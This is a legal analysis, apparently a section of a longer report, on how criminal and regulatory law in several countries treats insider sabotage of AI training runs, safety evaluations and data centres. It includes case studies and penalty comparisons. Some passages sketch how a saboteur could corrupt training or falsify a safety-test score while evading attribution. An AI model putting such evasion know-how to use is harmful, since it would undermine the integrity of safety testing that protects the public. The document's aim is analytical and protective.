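A federal jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. On 21 August 2025, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and postponed the decision on restitution. It is unclear whether he appealed, and no ruling on an appeal appears to be public.

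Thomas, convicted of the same offence, served four months and had to pay $131,391 in restitution. The difference is probably partly due to scale, because Lu's sabotage lasted longer, affected thousands of people and cost his employer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A programmer could hide a similar switch in training software, set to corrupt the model a month after he leaves. An attempt at offence (A) carries the same ten-year maximum as the completed offence if the attack would have caused one of the listed harms, so he could face a long sentence even if it failed. If a colleague found the switch before it did anything, the main issue at trial would be what the programmer had meant it to do.

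### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance's dispute with a former intern is the best-known allegation that an insider sabotaged the training of an AI model. The intern, surnamed Tian, was a doctoral student in the company's commercial technology team. TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance alleges he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. Mo and Goh (2024), citing the Chinese outlet *Legal Weekly* and an internal memo that the outlet had seen, describe the allegation as deliberately sabotaging training tasks by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. Tian didn't immediately reply to their messages, and the allegations remain unproven.

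ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. In October, after rumours had spread online, the company confirmed in a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It had also informed his university and industry associations.

According to rumours, the sabotage cost millions of dollars and affected more than 8,000 GPUs. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) included a figure of $10 million. ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated" and said the interference had affected one research project and none of its official projects or other business.

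The following month, news came out that ByteDance had sued him. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, reports that the company mentioned the lawsuit in an internal disciplinary notice. It asked the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, lists two further demands, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. The court accepted the case, but no judgment appears to be public. The 8 million yuan is therefore only what ByteDance claimed, and it is about a ninth of the sum in the headline.

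Tampering with a training run can be an offence under Article 286 of China's Criminal Law, which prohibits unlawfully deleting, changing or adding to the data or programs in a computer system if the consequences are serious. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 15 if the consequences are especially serious. Under a 2011 judicial interpretation, an economic loss of 10,000 yuan is enough for "serious" and 50,000 yuan for "especially serious". ByteDance's claim is for 8 million yuan, 160 times the higher threshold.

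So the size of the alleged loss doesn't explain why the case was civil. The news reports don't give a reason, but several are plausible. A company controls its own lawsuit, whereas police and prosecutors control a criminal case and can drop it or extend it to matters the company would prefer to keep private. A civil court also has a lower standard of proof. If ByteDance mainly wanted a public apology to end the rumours, a lawsuit was the natural way to ask for one. The lawsuit doesn't rule out a separate police investigation.

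It is also not entirely clear whether Article 286 covers silent corruption. In a case that the Supreme People's Court published in 2018 as guidance for other courts, officials in Xi'an had stuffed cotton yarn into the sampler of an air-quality monitoring station, which badly distorted its readings. The court treated this as damage to a computer system, although the computer was working perfectly. Falsifying a safety test by tampering with its inputs is very similar. But in another guiding case, from 2020, the court convicted defendants who had altered data on websites' servers of illegally controlling a computer system instead, because they had not seriously impaired how the servers worked. A lawyer defending someone who had altered a model's weights would rely on the second case.

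Chinese civil courts have recognised that a model's parameters are worth protecting. The Beijing government casebook *科技法治典型案例集* describes a dispute over a phone effect that turned users' faces into cartoons. A competitor had used the structure and parameters of the developer's model without permission, and the courts awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages plus 100,000 yuan in costs. The award shows that Chinese courts will put a value on a model, but the developer's model still worked afterwards, so the case doesn't show how they would value a damaged one.

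### Britain, the European Union and Germany

Britain has the clearest wording on silent corruption. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows that it is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. The section expressly covers impairing the reliability of data, so it applies to a changed test score without any need to argue about what counts as damage. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and a separate offence with a heavier maximum covers attacks that cause certain kinds of serious damage.

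British courts also separate permission to use a system from permission to harm it. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. His lawyers argued that a company with an email address consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this consent didn't cover messages sent to overwhelm the system.

Because recklessness is enough, section 3 could apply to the engineer who knowingly ran banned code on the main cluster and didn't care about the result. The prosecutor would have to prove that he knew he had no permission and was aware of the risk. The American damage offences would probably not cover the same conduct.

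The European Union's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to create certain offences in their own criminal law. Article 4 covers seriously hindering or interrupting an information system by interfering with data, and Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing the data itself. Both apply only to someone who acts intentionally and without right. Crashing a training cluster falls under Article 4. Quietly changing a model's weights may not hinder the system at all, so Article 5 is the safer basis. For both offences, states must provide a maximum sentence of at least two years, except in minor cases, and the figure is higher for graver attacks, including those on critical infrastructure.

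In Germany, stopping a system can carry a longer sentence than falsifying its data. Section 303b of the Criminal Code, on computer sabotage, applies to anyone who significantly disrupts data processing of substantial importance to another person. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five if the processing is important to a business or public authority. Particularly serious cases, such as those with very large financial losses, carry six months to ten years. Unlawfully altering data is a separate offence under section 303a, with a maximum of two years.

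An AI developer's training run would easily count as important to its business. It is less clear that an employee "disrupts" data processing if he changes the weights and the cluster carries on computing. His lawyer can argue that he only altered data, which would reduce the maximum sentence from five years to two. The prosecutor would answer that data processing is already disrupted when it produces false results. That seems the better view for a safety test, since the whole purpose of the processing is to produce a correct score, but it is less obvious for a small change to a large model.

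Except in the particularly serious cases, German prosecutors can pursue these offences only if the victim formally requests it or there is a special public interest. A developer that wants to keep a falsified safety test quiet could therefore decline to make a request, and the prosecutor would then have to establish the special public interest.

### Sabotage or a bug

In all these countries, the prosecutor must first prove that someone interfered with the system. This is difficult with AI training because runs often fail without interference. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A saboteur who crashed the run twice a week would have added only about 15 interruptions to that total.

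Prosecutors in ordinary computer cases have relied on patterns of behaviour. At Thomas's trial, company employees and outside experts testified that a normal malfunction couldn't explain the problems, and that the changes didn't look like routine maintenance or a beginner's mistakes. Costa also noted that Thomas had used a colleague's credentials to enter the office, had resigned as soon as he finished, and had timed the worst damage to happen after he left. Lu's own conduct helped the prosecution, because he had named one program with the Japanese word for destruction, searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly, and erased data from his laptop on the day he had to return it.

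A careful saboteur on an AI team would leave prosecutors much less evidence than Thomas did. He could change a setting that controls how fast a model learns, one his colleagues adjust all the time, and describe the result as a failed experiment. Without messages or searches that reveal his purpose, a jury might reasonably doubt that he intended any damage. Experts at Thomas's trial could also compare his acts with well-established practice for running an office network, but experts on training large models often disagree about why a run failed.

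The prosecutor also has to connect the act to a person. In *United States v. Ibrahimshah Shahulhameed* (Boggs, 2015), investigators traced an attack on Toyota's servers to the company laptop and user account of a contractor who had lost his job a few hours earlier. Some research teams run jobs through one shared account or let AI agents submit them, which makes the account name weak evidence of who acted. The suspect may also be one of the administrators who can edit the logs.

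Falsified test scores can be easier to prove than a corrupted training run if the developer has kept the model's original answers. An investigator can rescore those answers with a clean copy of the software and compare the results. If only the totals survive, the investigator has to run the test again, and the score may change by chance. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks, two runs without tampering will often differ by two percentage points or more. A saboteur who moved the score by two points could therefore plausibly blame chance.

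Investigators also need to find out when the corruption began. Some developers record a hash of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hashes are stored somewhere the suspect can't reach, an investigator can tell which checkpoints were changed after they were saved. But if the training data or software was already corrupt when the checkpoint was made, the faulty file will still match its hash. The engineers then have to go back to an older checkpoint and repeat part of the training with clean software. Even a clean repeat may not produce identical numbers, since thousands of chips can add up their results in a slightly different order each time.

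The date of the tampering determines who still had a working password, which losses and computers fall within the one-year periods in the American list of harms, and whether anyone can still bring a case. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from the completion of the offence, even if nobody knew about it. A company suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has two years, but it can count them from the day it discovered the damage. If a saboteur corrupts a model in 2026 and the developer finds out in 2032, the developer may still be able to sue him after the deadline for a federal prosecution has passed.

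## Critical-infrastructure status and the duties of operators

Regulators can require developers to keep the hashes and logs that help investigators work out when silent corruption occurred, which criminal law doesn't do. Governments often begin regulating an industry by treating it as critical infrastructure, meaning facilities that a law or government lists as essential to society. The legal effects differ by country, but they apply almost entirely to the company that runs the facility rather than to attackers.

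### From designation to a fine

Governments first decide what counts as critical infrastructure. In the United States, the president lists sectors in a directive, and Congress can add more by law. British ministers can announce the status themselves, but Parliament must create or authorise any legal duties attached to it. The European Union names industries in a directive, which each member state writes into its own law.

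Where critical-infrastructure status brings duties, they are similar across countries. The operator must assess its risks, such as a burst pipe or a dismissed engineer whose password still works, and take proportionate measures, such as locks, backups, spare power and limits on who can change what. After a serious incident, it must send the regulator a brief warning, often within a day, and a fuller report later. The regulator can demand documents, order an audit or send inspectors. If it finds a failing, it can order the operator to correct it and, in most countries, seek or impose a fine.

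Operators are fined for failing to take sensible precautions. An operator that took them may owe nothing even if arson destroys one of its data halls, but one that kept its only backup beside the original may be fined before any attack occurs.

Designating a data centre as critical infrastructure doesn't by itself raise the maximum sentence for attacking it. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, an intruder who shuts down an American data centre through its cooling controls faces the same maximum whether or not the site is designated. Legislators have to write heavier penalties for attacks on critical infrastructure into the criminal law, as some have done. Operator duties help prosecutors in a smaller way, by producing dated reports and making it harder for a company to keep a falsified test secret.

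### A list without many duties in the United States

A presidential memorandum of April 2024 (NSM-22) lists 16 critical sectors and gives each a lead agency. Data centres have no sector of their own. Mark Montgomery's *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026) places them partly under information technology and partly under communications. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the lead agency for both.

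The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th critical-infrastructure sector. It argues that no agency is now responsible for leading the response to an attack on them, and that no federal rule requires background checks on everyone with access to the machines. Johnson (2026) writes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that a new sector would also make federal services, tools and resources available.

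None of that is a binding security rule. Montgomery made the same point about his proposed sector for space systems, which would organise the government rather than regulate the industry. American electricity companies must meet security standards, but only because Congress passed a separate law in 2005. The maximum fine for breaking them is more than $1 million per violation per day.

Montgomery testified on 29 April 2026 before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security. Representative Vince Fong asked whether Congress should copy Britain, which treats data centres, space and telecommunications as separate sectors, and MeriTalk reports that all the witnesses agreed. In his written testimony, however, Montgomery recommended a new sector only for space, and asked Congress to make CISA explain where data centres fit in the present scheme. He also gave reasons to doubt how much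 CISA could do with another sector. In key areas, 40% of the agency's positions were vacant, the president had proposed cutting its funding by a further $707 million, and its latest public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015.

The following week Representative Suhas Subramanyam introduced H.R. 8711, the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would require the Department of Homeland Security to write a strategy for defending data centres against outside attackers and protecting the communities around them. Some of Subramanyam's constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre, according to his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026). The strategy would also consider power lines and water systems. As described, the bill gives the department a task and doesn't address fines for operators or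 sentences for attackers. The House referred it to two committees on introduction in May 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Incident reporting is the duty most likely to reach American data centres soon. The 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires covered companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty begins only when CISA's final rules take effect, and Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* expected them in autumn 2026. CISA's draft rules would cover more than 300,000 organisations, including companies in a listed sector that are too big to count as small businesses. A large data-centre operator would probably be covered through the information technology sector, without needing a sector of its own.

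The Act sets no fixed fine for a missed report. CISA can issue a subpoena, and if the company ignores it, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. A petrol bomb attack also probably would not count as a cyber incident.

Other federal rules apply to data centres whether or not they count as critical. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists reviews of foreign investment, the Justice Department's data security programme and export controls. These mainly concern what foreign adversaries might own, see or obtain, and would do little to stop a domestic arsonist.

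### Britain's unfinished bill

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to Prospect's *Right infrastructure, right place*. The status gave operators closer contact with the security agencies and government help in an emergency, but it created no legal duties for them.

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add duties for data centre operators by regulating the centres as an essential service, alongside water and electricity. The version introduced in November 2025 covers sites with computing equipment rated at one megawatt or more, or ten megawatts if the site serves only its owner's needs. The communications regulator Ofcom and the Secretary of State would jointly oversee these sites, according to Comms Council UK (2026). Under the existing rules, regulators can enter premises,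 examine documents and test systems.

After learning of a serious incident, an operator would have 24 hours to send a first notice and 72 hours to send a full report. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the operator would then have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and keep them informed. The reporting duty also covers significant security breaches that have not disrupted the service, so an operator might have to report silent corruption.

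As introduced, the bill sets a maximum fine for breaching the main duties of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lesser breaches carry fines of up to £10 million or 2%. Because 4% of turnover exceeds £17 million once turnover passes £425 million, the percentage determines the maximum fine for the largest cloud companies.

The bill was not yet law at the end of November 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expects that even after the bill passes, the duties will not start until secondary legislation and codes of practice are in place.

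The text has also been changing. In October the government announced that it would look at how operators could report near misses (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

### The European directives and an Australian comparison

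The NIS2 directive, the EU's main law on the security of essential services, already covers companies that sell data-centre services, generally if they are medium-sized or larger. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but many were late. Germany's version took effect only in December 2025.

An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The authorities can inspect large operators on site, make random checks and order security audits. If a company ignores their orders, they can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive acting as a manager. The maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for "essential" entities, which include most large operators. For the smaller "important" entities, the figures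 are €7 million and 1.4%. These figures come from the directive as adopted in 2022, which the European Commission proposed to amend in other respects in January 2026.

A separate 2024 EU regulation defines which data-centre incidents are serious enough to report. They include a complete outage, a service restricted for more than an hour, a breach of physical access, and a suspected malicious act that compromises the integrity of data. So an operator that finds that an intruder has altered a customer's stored model must report it even if no machine stopped.

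The Critical Entities Resilience Directive concerns physical threats such as arson. It gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify critical entities, which must then assess their risks, take protective measures and report serious incidents. Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, including data centres, from those duties because NIS2 already requires protection against both physical and digital hazards. The directive matters more for the power company that supplies the data centre. Member states set their own fines under the directive, with no common ceiling.

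Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 applies to commercial data storage and processing mainly when the customer is a government body, or another critical business that stores important data there. The operator must keep a risk management programme and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. At the start of 2026, the maximum penalty for a company without a programme was about A$330,000, far below the maximum under Europe's percentage-based fines.

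| Law | Does it bind private data centres? | Deadline for the first report | Fine ceiling for the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incident-reporting Act | Only once final rules take effect | 72 hours | No fixed fine |
| UK bill | Not yet | 24 hours | £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| NIS2, essential entities | Yes, through national law | 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Australian Act | Only for certain customers | 12 hours for the most serious | About A$330,000 |

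### Training clusters and test systems under these rules

None of these regimes singles out training clusters or evaluation infrastructure. A site falls under them because of its size, owner or customers, regardless of the work its machines do.

The preamble to NIS2 excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models in its own building may therefore escape the data-centre rules, although they would apply to its landlord if it rented the space. The developer might still come under NIS2 for another reason, such as selling cloud computing. The British bill would cover the developer's building from ten megawatts, which a large training cluster easily exceeds.

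Evaluation infrastructure is more likely to fall below the power threshold. One megawatt can run roughly eight racks of the densest AI servers sold in 2025, and a team needs far less power than that to keep a secret test set, scoring software and years of records. The American Security Project would limit its proposed sector to the largest sites, using the threshold in a 2025 executive order that covers projects needing more than 100 megawatts of new power. This would exclude a small test laboratory, however important its results were.

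The company that runs the building may also be different from the company that runs the test. A landlord that supplies power, cooling and locked cages can't see a tenant's scoring software, so making the landlord improve its security would not stop one of the tenant's employees from changing a fail to a pass. The British duty to inform customers has a similar limit. If an attack stopped a safety test, the landlord would have to inform its customer, the developer, but not the people whom an unsafe model might hurt.

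SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to designate AI as a critical-infrastructure sector, explicitly including training, frontier models and data centres. The sector would probably also cover testing, as part of development.

In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed letting ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Their amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), expressly covers data centres used for the "training, deployment or operation" of AI. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills, and could face up to two years in prison if they failed to do so. The amendment treats a training site as a possible source of danger rather than a possible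 target of sabotage. Peers often table amendments to draw out ministers' views, and many never become law.

### Laws that oblige developers to test

The EU's AI Act, which regulates developers, comes closest among existing laws to protecting both training and testing. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must report serious incidents. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure", whether it owns or rents the buildings.

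Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the developer's compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to show it. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to other breaches of the developer's duties and to giving the Commission false information. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

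Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have their safety work audited, so outside scrutiny doesn't have to wait for an official's request. But auditors often depend on records. If an insider has changed the scores and the original answers no longer exist, an honest auditor may approve a false result.

A stricter proposal, an amendment from the British peer Baroness Kidron, would require certain AI services to pass an assessment by the AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before they become available in the United Kingdom. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko also sought amendments on statutory powers for the institute.

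Laws such as the AI Act bind developers because they are meant to stop companies from skipping tests or hiding bad results. A company accepts these duties by putting a model on the market. A saboteur has not done so, and a fine for refusing access to a model can't apply to him. If he burns the test records, a prosecutor has to use the ordinary criminal law. The same is true of an employee who falsifies a score, because any fine under the AI Act would fall on his employer.

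A legal duty to evaluate a model can reduce the harm a saboteur causes, because it gives managers a strong reason to repeat a destroyed test before release. Article 101 requires intent or negligence, so a developer that loses its records in a fire despite good backups has a defence, though one that kept only a single copy might not.

### Why put duties on the victim?

The usual argument for imposing duties on operators is that they can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. They control the doors, passwords and backups, whereas the police generally arrive after the damage. Backups also limit the damage from attackers whom the threat of prison doesn't deter, including those in another country.

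The operator may still spend too little if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost the operator $40 million and outsiders $200 million. A second copy of the operator's records at another site would prevent all these losses and would cost $1 million a year. The copy would save the operator an average of $400,000 a year, so the operator has no financial reason to pay for it. Counting everyone's losses, the copy would save an average of $2.4 million a year, more than twice its cost.

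The UK government defends its bill on similar grounds, arguing that the harm from an outage spreads far beyond the technology sector because 28% of British businesses, and 62% of large ones, rely on data-centre services. Montgomery gives the example of an accidental Amazon Web Services failure in October 2025, which disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day.

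The argument is weaker when someone other than the operator is better placed to act. For example, a tenant can protect its test scores more cheaply than the operator can. Neither of them can do much to stop a drone attack.

The most common objection to these duties is their cost. Staff have to write risk assessments and prepare reports, sometimes for several authorities about the same incident. Mondaq's article on the American reporting rules notes that communications companies already have reporting duties under other federal agencies' rules. Large companies can absorb the expense more easily than small ones, so heavy duties may concentrate computing in fewer companies and make each site a more attractive target. Size thresholds protect small operators, but they also leave out small test laboratories.

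Britain is also trying incentives. Under a policy announced on 28 October 2026, "strategic" data centres may move up the queue for a grid connection if they meet five tests, including cyber standards above the legal baseline (Legal 500, *Power For A Promise*, 2026). Developers badly need electricity, so this may persuade them to meet such standards more quickly than the threat of a fine would.

Fines can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. The reporting deadline usually runs from when the operator becomes aware of an incident, so a company that suspects somebody has tampered with its model could delay the deadline by putting off the investigation. Regulators can reduce this temptation by being lenient with companies that report promptly and punishing those that monitor poorly.

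Another objection is that an official list of critical sites would show attackers where to strike. Designating data centres as a critical sector doesn't make their addresses public, and large data centres are hard to hide anyway. Seth Pendley drew a map of his target without an official list. But regulators need to know which sites they regulate, and anyone who stole their records would have a useful guide to the industry. Australian law forbids the government to make its register of critical assets public.

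Too much secrecy is also dangerous. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that the first officer to reach a site should already know that it is important. Giving local police and fire services confidential access to the relevant entries would address most of this concern. They would rarely need a timetable of which halls were running safety tests, and it would be much more dangerous in the wrong hands than a list of buildings.

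## Laws that already set penalties by what was attacked

Some legislatures have set heavier criminal penalties for attacks on particular targets. The heavier penalty must depend on a fact that a prosecutor can prove, and legislatures have used the type of facility, the interruption of a service, a danger to the public, and the research purpose of the target. Research purpose is an unusual basis, but it is the closest precedent for punishing an attack on an AI safety test more heavily than an attack on a chatbot. France has used it since 2008 to protect trials of genetically modified (GM) crops.

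### A listed type of facility

The simplest method is to list the protected facilities. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together businesses and mostly conservative state legislators, writes model laws for US states to copy. Its draft *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, available in June 2026, lists data centres alongside power stations, pipelines, hospitals and many other facilities.

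Under the draft, knowingly damaging a listed facility would be a felony. If the attacker meant to impair or defeat its operation, the offence would become sabotage, a higher class of felony. A death, a serious injury or a substantial interruption of an essential service could raise the class again. The draft leaves the classes blank for each state to fill in, but it suggests prison terms for theft of up to 15 years if the property is worth less than $25,000, and up to 20 years if it is worth more or if the theft foreseeably threatened lives or essential services.

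The draft has no size threshold, so it would cover every AI data centre. Its definition of sabotage includes malicious code and false commands, which would cover many cases of silent corruption. But the class of felony would not depend on what work the computers were doing. The judge would have to consider the risk to life, the length and extent of the interruption, environmental harm, repair costs, intent and planning, but not lost information. The draft binds no state, and as of June ALEC's members had not yet approved it.

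A bill in Congress, H.R. 3278, would set much harsher penalties. According to *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Act*, a summary on the bill-tracking website PolicySoup, anyone who committed an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act involving critical infrastructure would face 30 years to life in prison. The current maximum for a first offence of intentional damage is usually ten years. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

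Whether H.R. 3278 would protect an AI data centre depends on its definition of critical infrastructure. The usual federal definition covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, the national economy or public health. A prosecutor could argue that a large cloud site that banks and hospitals depend on meets this definition, but could not easily argue the same for a cluster training one company's next model.

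Article 9(4) of the European Union's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to set a maximum sentence of at least five years, instead of the ordinary two, for interfering with a critical infrastructure information system or its data. The directive's preamble gives power plants, transport networks and government networks as examples of critical infrastructure, but doesn't mention data centres. The omission may not matter much in practice, because the five-year figure also applies to any attack that causes serious damage. Wrecking a long training run could count as serious damage, though changing a few test scores might not.

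### An interrupted service

Other laws base the penalty on what happened to the service. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026) adds new offences to the state's existing ban on unauthorised computer access, and these took effect on 1 October 2026. Access alone carries up to three years in prison and a $1,000 fine. If the intruder intends to interrupt or impair critical infrastructure, the maximum rises to five years and $25,000. If the act actually interrupts or impairs it, or locks out an authorised user, the maximum is ten years and $50,000.

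The ten-year offence doesn't appear to require intent to interrupt anything. An intruder who only wanted to look around but accidentally crashed a hospital's network could therefore face twice the maximum penalty of one who tried to crash it and failed, even though the difference between the two is partly luck.

The new maximum is also a smaller change than it appears. Maryland law already allowed up to ten years in prison for unauthorised access intended to make a computer malfunction, if the victim lost at least $10,000. A deliberate shutdown of an AI data centre would nearly always cost more than that, so for such an attack the 2026 act raises the maximum fine but not the maximum prison term. The act makes more difference when the loss is below $10,000 or the intruder didn't intend the interruption.

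Maryland's act defines critical infrastructure, without naming data centres, as systems so vital to the state, a county or a municipality that losing a component would have a debilitating effect on public safety, economic security, health, transport or utilities. A data hall that routes emergency calls should qualify. A training cluster probably wouldn't, although a prosecutor might argue that a county depended economically on a campus that paid much of the county's tax revenue. The offences also require a computer intrusion or a related act, such as misusing a password, so they don't cover a purely physical attack, such as one with a petrol bomb.

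The US sentencing guideline for computer crime, 2B1.1, takes into account both the type of system attacked and the effect of the attack. Under the version in force at the start of 2026, a judge adds two offence levels for a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act conviction involving a system used to operate critical infrastructure. If the attack substantially disrupted critical infrastructure, the judge adds six levels and raises the total to 24 if it is still lower. For a first offender, the sentencing range at level 24 is 51 to 63 months in prison.

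The two-level increase makes no difference to the typical saboteur's sentence, because intentional damage already adds four levels and the judge applies only the largest of these increases. The infrastructure rule matters only if he causes a substantial disruption, which adds two further levels and sets a minimum offence level of 24. The guideline's examples of critical infrastructure include electricity, water, telecommunications and banking. An attack on an AI data centre could qualify if it shut down banks or phone companies that used it. Stopping a training run or a safety test would rarely qualify.

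### A danger to the public

Section 3ZA of Britain's Computer Misuse Act defines the offence by the harm caused or risked, not by a list of facilities. Since 2015 it has applied to anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or national security. The offender must have intended such damage or been reckless about it. Damage to human welfare covers death, illness and injury, as well as disruption to supplies of food, water, energy or money, and to communications, transport and health services.

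The maximum sentence is 14 years, compared with 10 for the ordinary offence of impairing a computer. It rises to life imprisonment if the act causes or risks death, illness or injury on a serious scale, or serious damage to national security.

This law fits a falsified safety test better than the infrastructure laws do. Suppose an employee changes a fail to a pass on a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. No computer or service stops, but the false score may create a significant risk of deaths if managers rely on it when they release the model. Section 3ZA expressly covers acts that cause damage indirectly or are not its main cause, so the managers' decision wouldn't automatically protect the employee. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the model was dangerous and that the employee at least saw the risk. If the employee instead spoiled a training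 run and only delayed a product, section 3ZA would probably not apply, however much money the company lost.

| Law or proposal | Status | Penalty steps | Does it cover an AI data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC draft | Proposal | Felony for damage; higher classes for sabotage and aggravated cases | Yes, whatever its size |
| H.R. 3278 | Proposal | 30 years to life | Depends on the definition |
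| Directive 2013/40, Article 9(4) | In force through national laws | Maximum of at least 2 years, rising to at least 5 | If national law treats it as critical, or the damage is serious |
| Maryland act | In force | Up to 3, 5 or 10 years | Only if the state or a locality depends on it |
| Guideline 2B1.1 | In force, advisory | 2 extra levels, or 6 and a minimum of level 24 | Mainly if it supports other critical services |
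| Section 3ZA | In force | Up to 14 years, or life | If the attack seriously endangers the public |

### France's offence of destroying research crops

None of these laws gives research extra protection for its own sake. The US Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act gives laboratories that use animals the same protection as farms and zoos. France went further after years of attacks on GM crops by activists who later called themselves the *Faucheurs volontaires* (volunteer reapers).

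France's *LOI n° 2008-595 du 25 juin 2008 relative aux organismes génétiquement modifiés* (Légifrance, 2008) created a special offence of destroying or damaging an authorised plot of GM plants. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €75,000 fine if the plants are approved for the market. If the plot was authorised for any other purpose, usually research, the maximum is three years and €150,000. The justice ministry still gave the same figures in 2016.

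The penalty therefore depends on the type of permit, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the experiment was valuable or that the attacker understood it. The same law set up a public register of the location and nature of every GM plot, so an attacker could easily find out whether a field was commercial or experimental. AI safety tests have no equivalent permit or register.

The research penalty does not look severe compared with the law it replaced, although it is harsher than the commercial one. The justice ministry listed the older penalties in its 2006 reply to a parliamentary question, Vanneste's *Question écrite n° 101951*. Destroying someone else's crops carried up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. The maximum rose to five years and €75,000 if several people acted together, as they usually did, and to ten years and €150,000 if they endangered others.

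The 2008 law doubled the maximum fine for an ordinary group attack on a research plot and cut the maximum prison term from five years to three. It raised both maximums for a lone attacker. The government's reply to Roy's *Question écrite n° 16974* (2008) confirms that the Senate wanted shorter prison terms and higher financial penalties. Ministers had left the choice to the senators.

The government protected research because destroying it held back knowledge. In a 2010 reply to Carayon's *Question écrite n° 76015*, the agriculture ministry explained that scientists needed field trials to understand how a GM plant interacted with its environment, and that uprooting an authorised trial impeded scientific and technical progress in knowledge. "Consequently", it said, the offence carried three years in prison and a fine of €150,000.

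That explanation came two years after the law. Jean Bizet, the senator who steered the bill through committee, had given a different one during the debate (Sénat, *Compte rendu analytique officiel*, 2008). The government wanted to publish the exact location of each plot, and some senators feared that this would guide attackers. Bizet told them that the new offence came in return for that openness. His argument explains why GM crops received special protection, but not why research crops received more of it than commercial ones. Lost knowledge better explains the difference, although nobody seems to have shown why the loss justified one extra year rather than three.

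### The prosecutions at Poitiers and Colmar

The first test of the law came within weeks. *Les Faucheurs condamnés à Poitiers se pourvoient en cassation* (Noisette, 2012) reports that activists destroyed two trial plots near Poitiers, in the Vienne department, on 15 August 2008. Christophe Noisette writes for Inf'OGM, a French watchdog group critical of GM crops, and his reports are the fullest public account of these cases.

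The trial court in Poitiers acquitted all eight defendants because the charge was for destroying a commercial crop, but the plots were experimental (Noisette, *OGM*, 2012). The appeal court changed the charge and convicted them in February 2012. First offenders received suspended fines, while José Bové, a farmer and politician, had to pay €1,200. The defence lawyer argued that the type of plot was now an element of the offence, so the court couldn't simply replace one type with the other.

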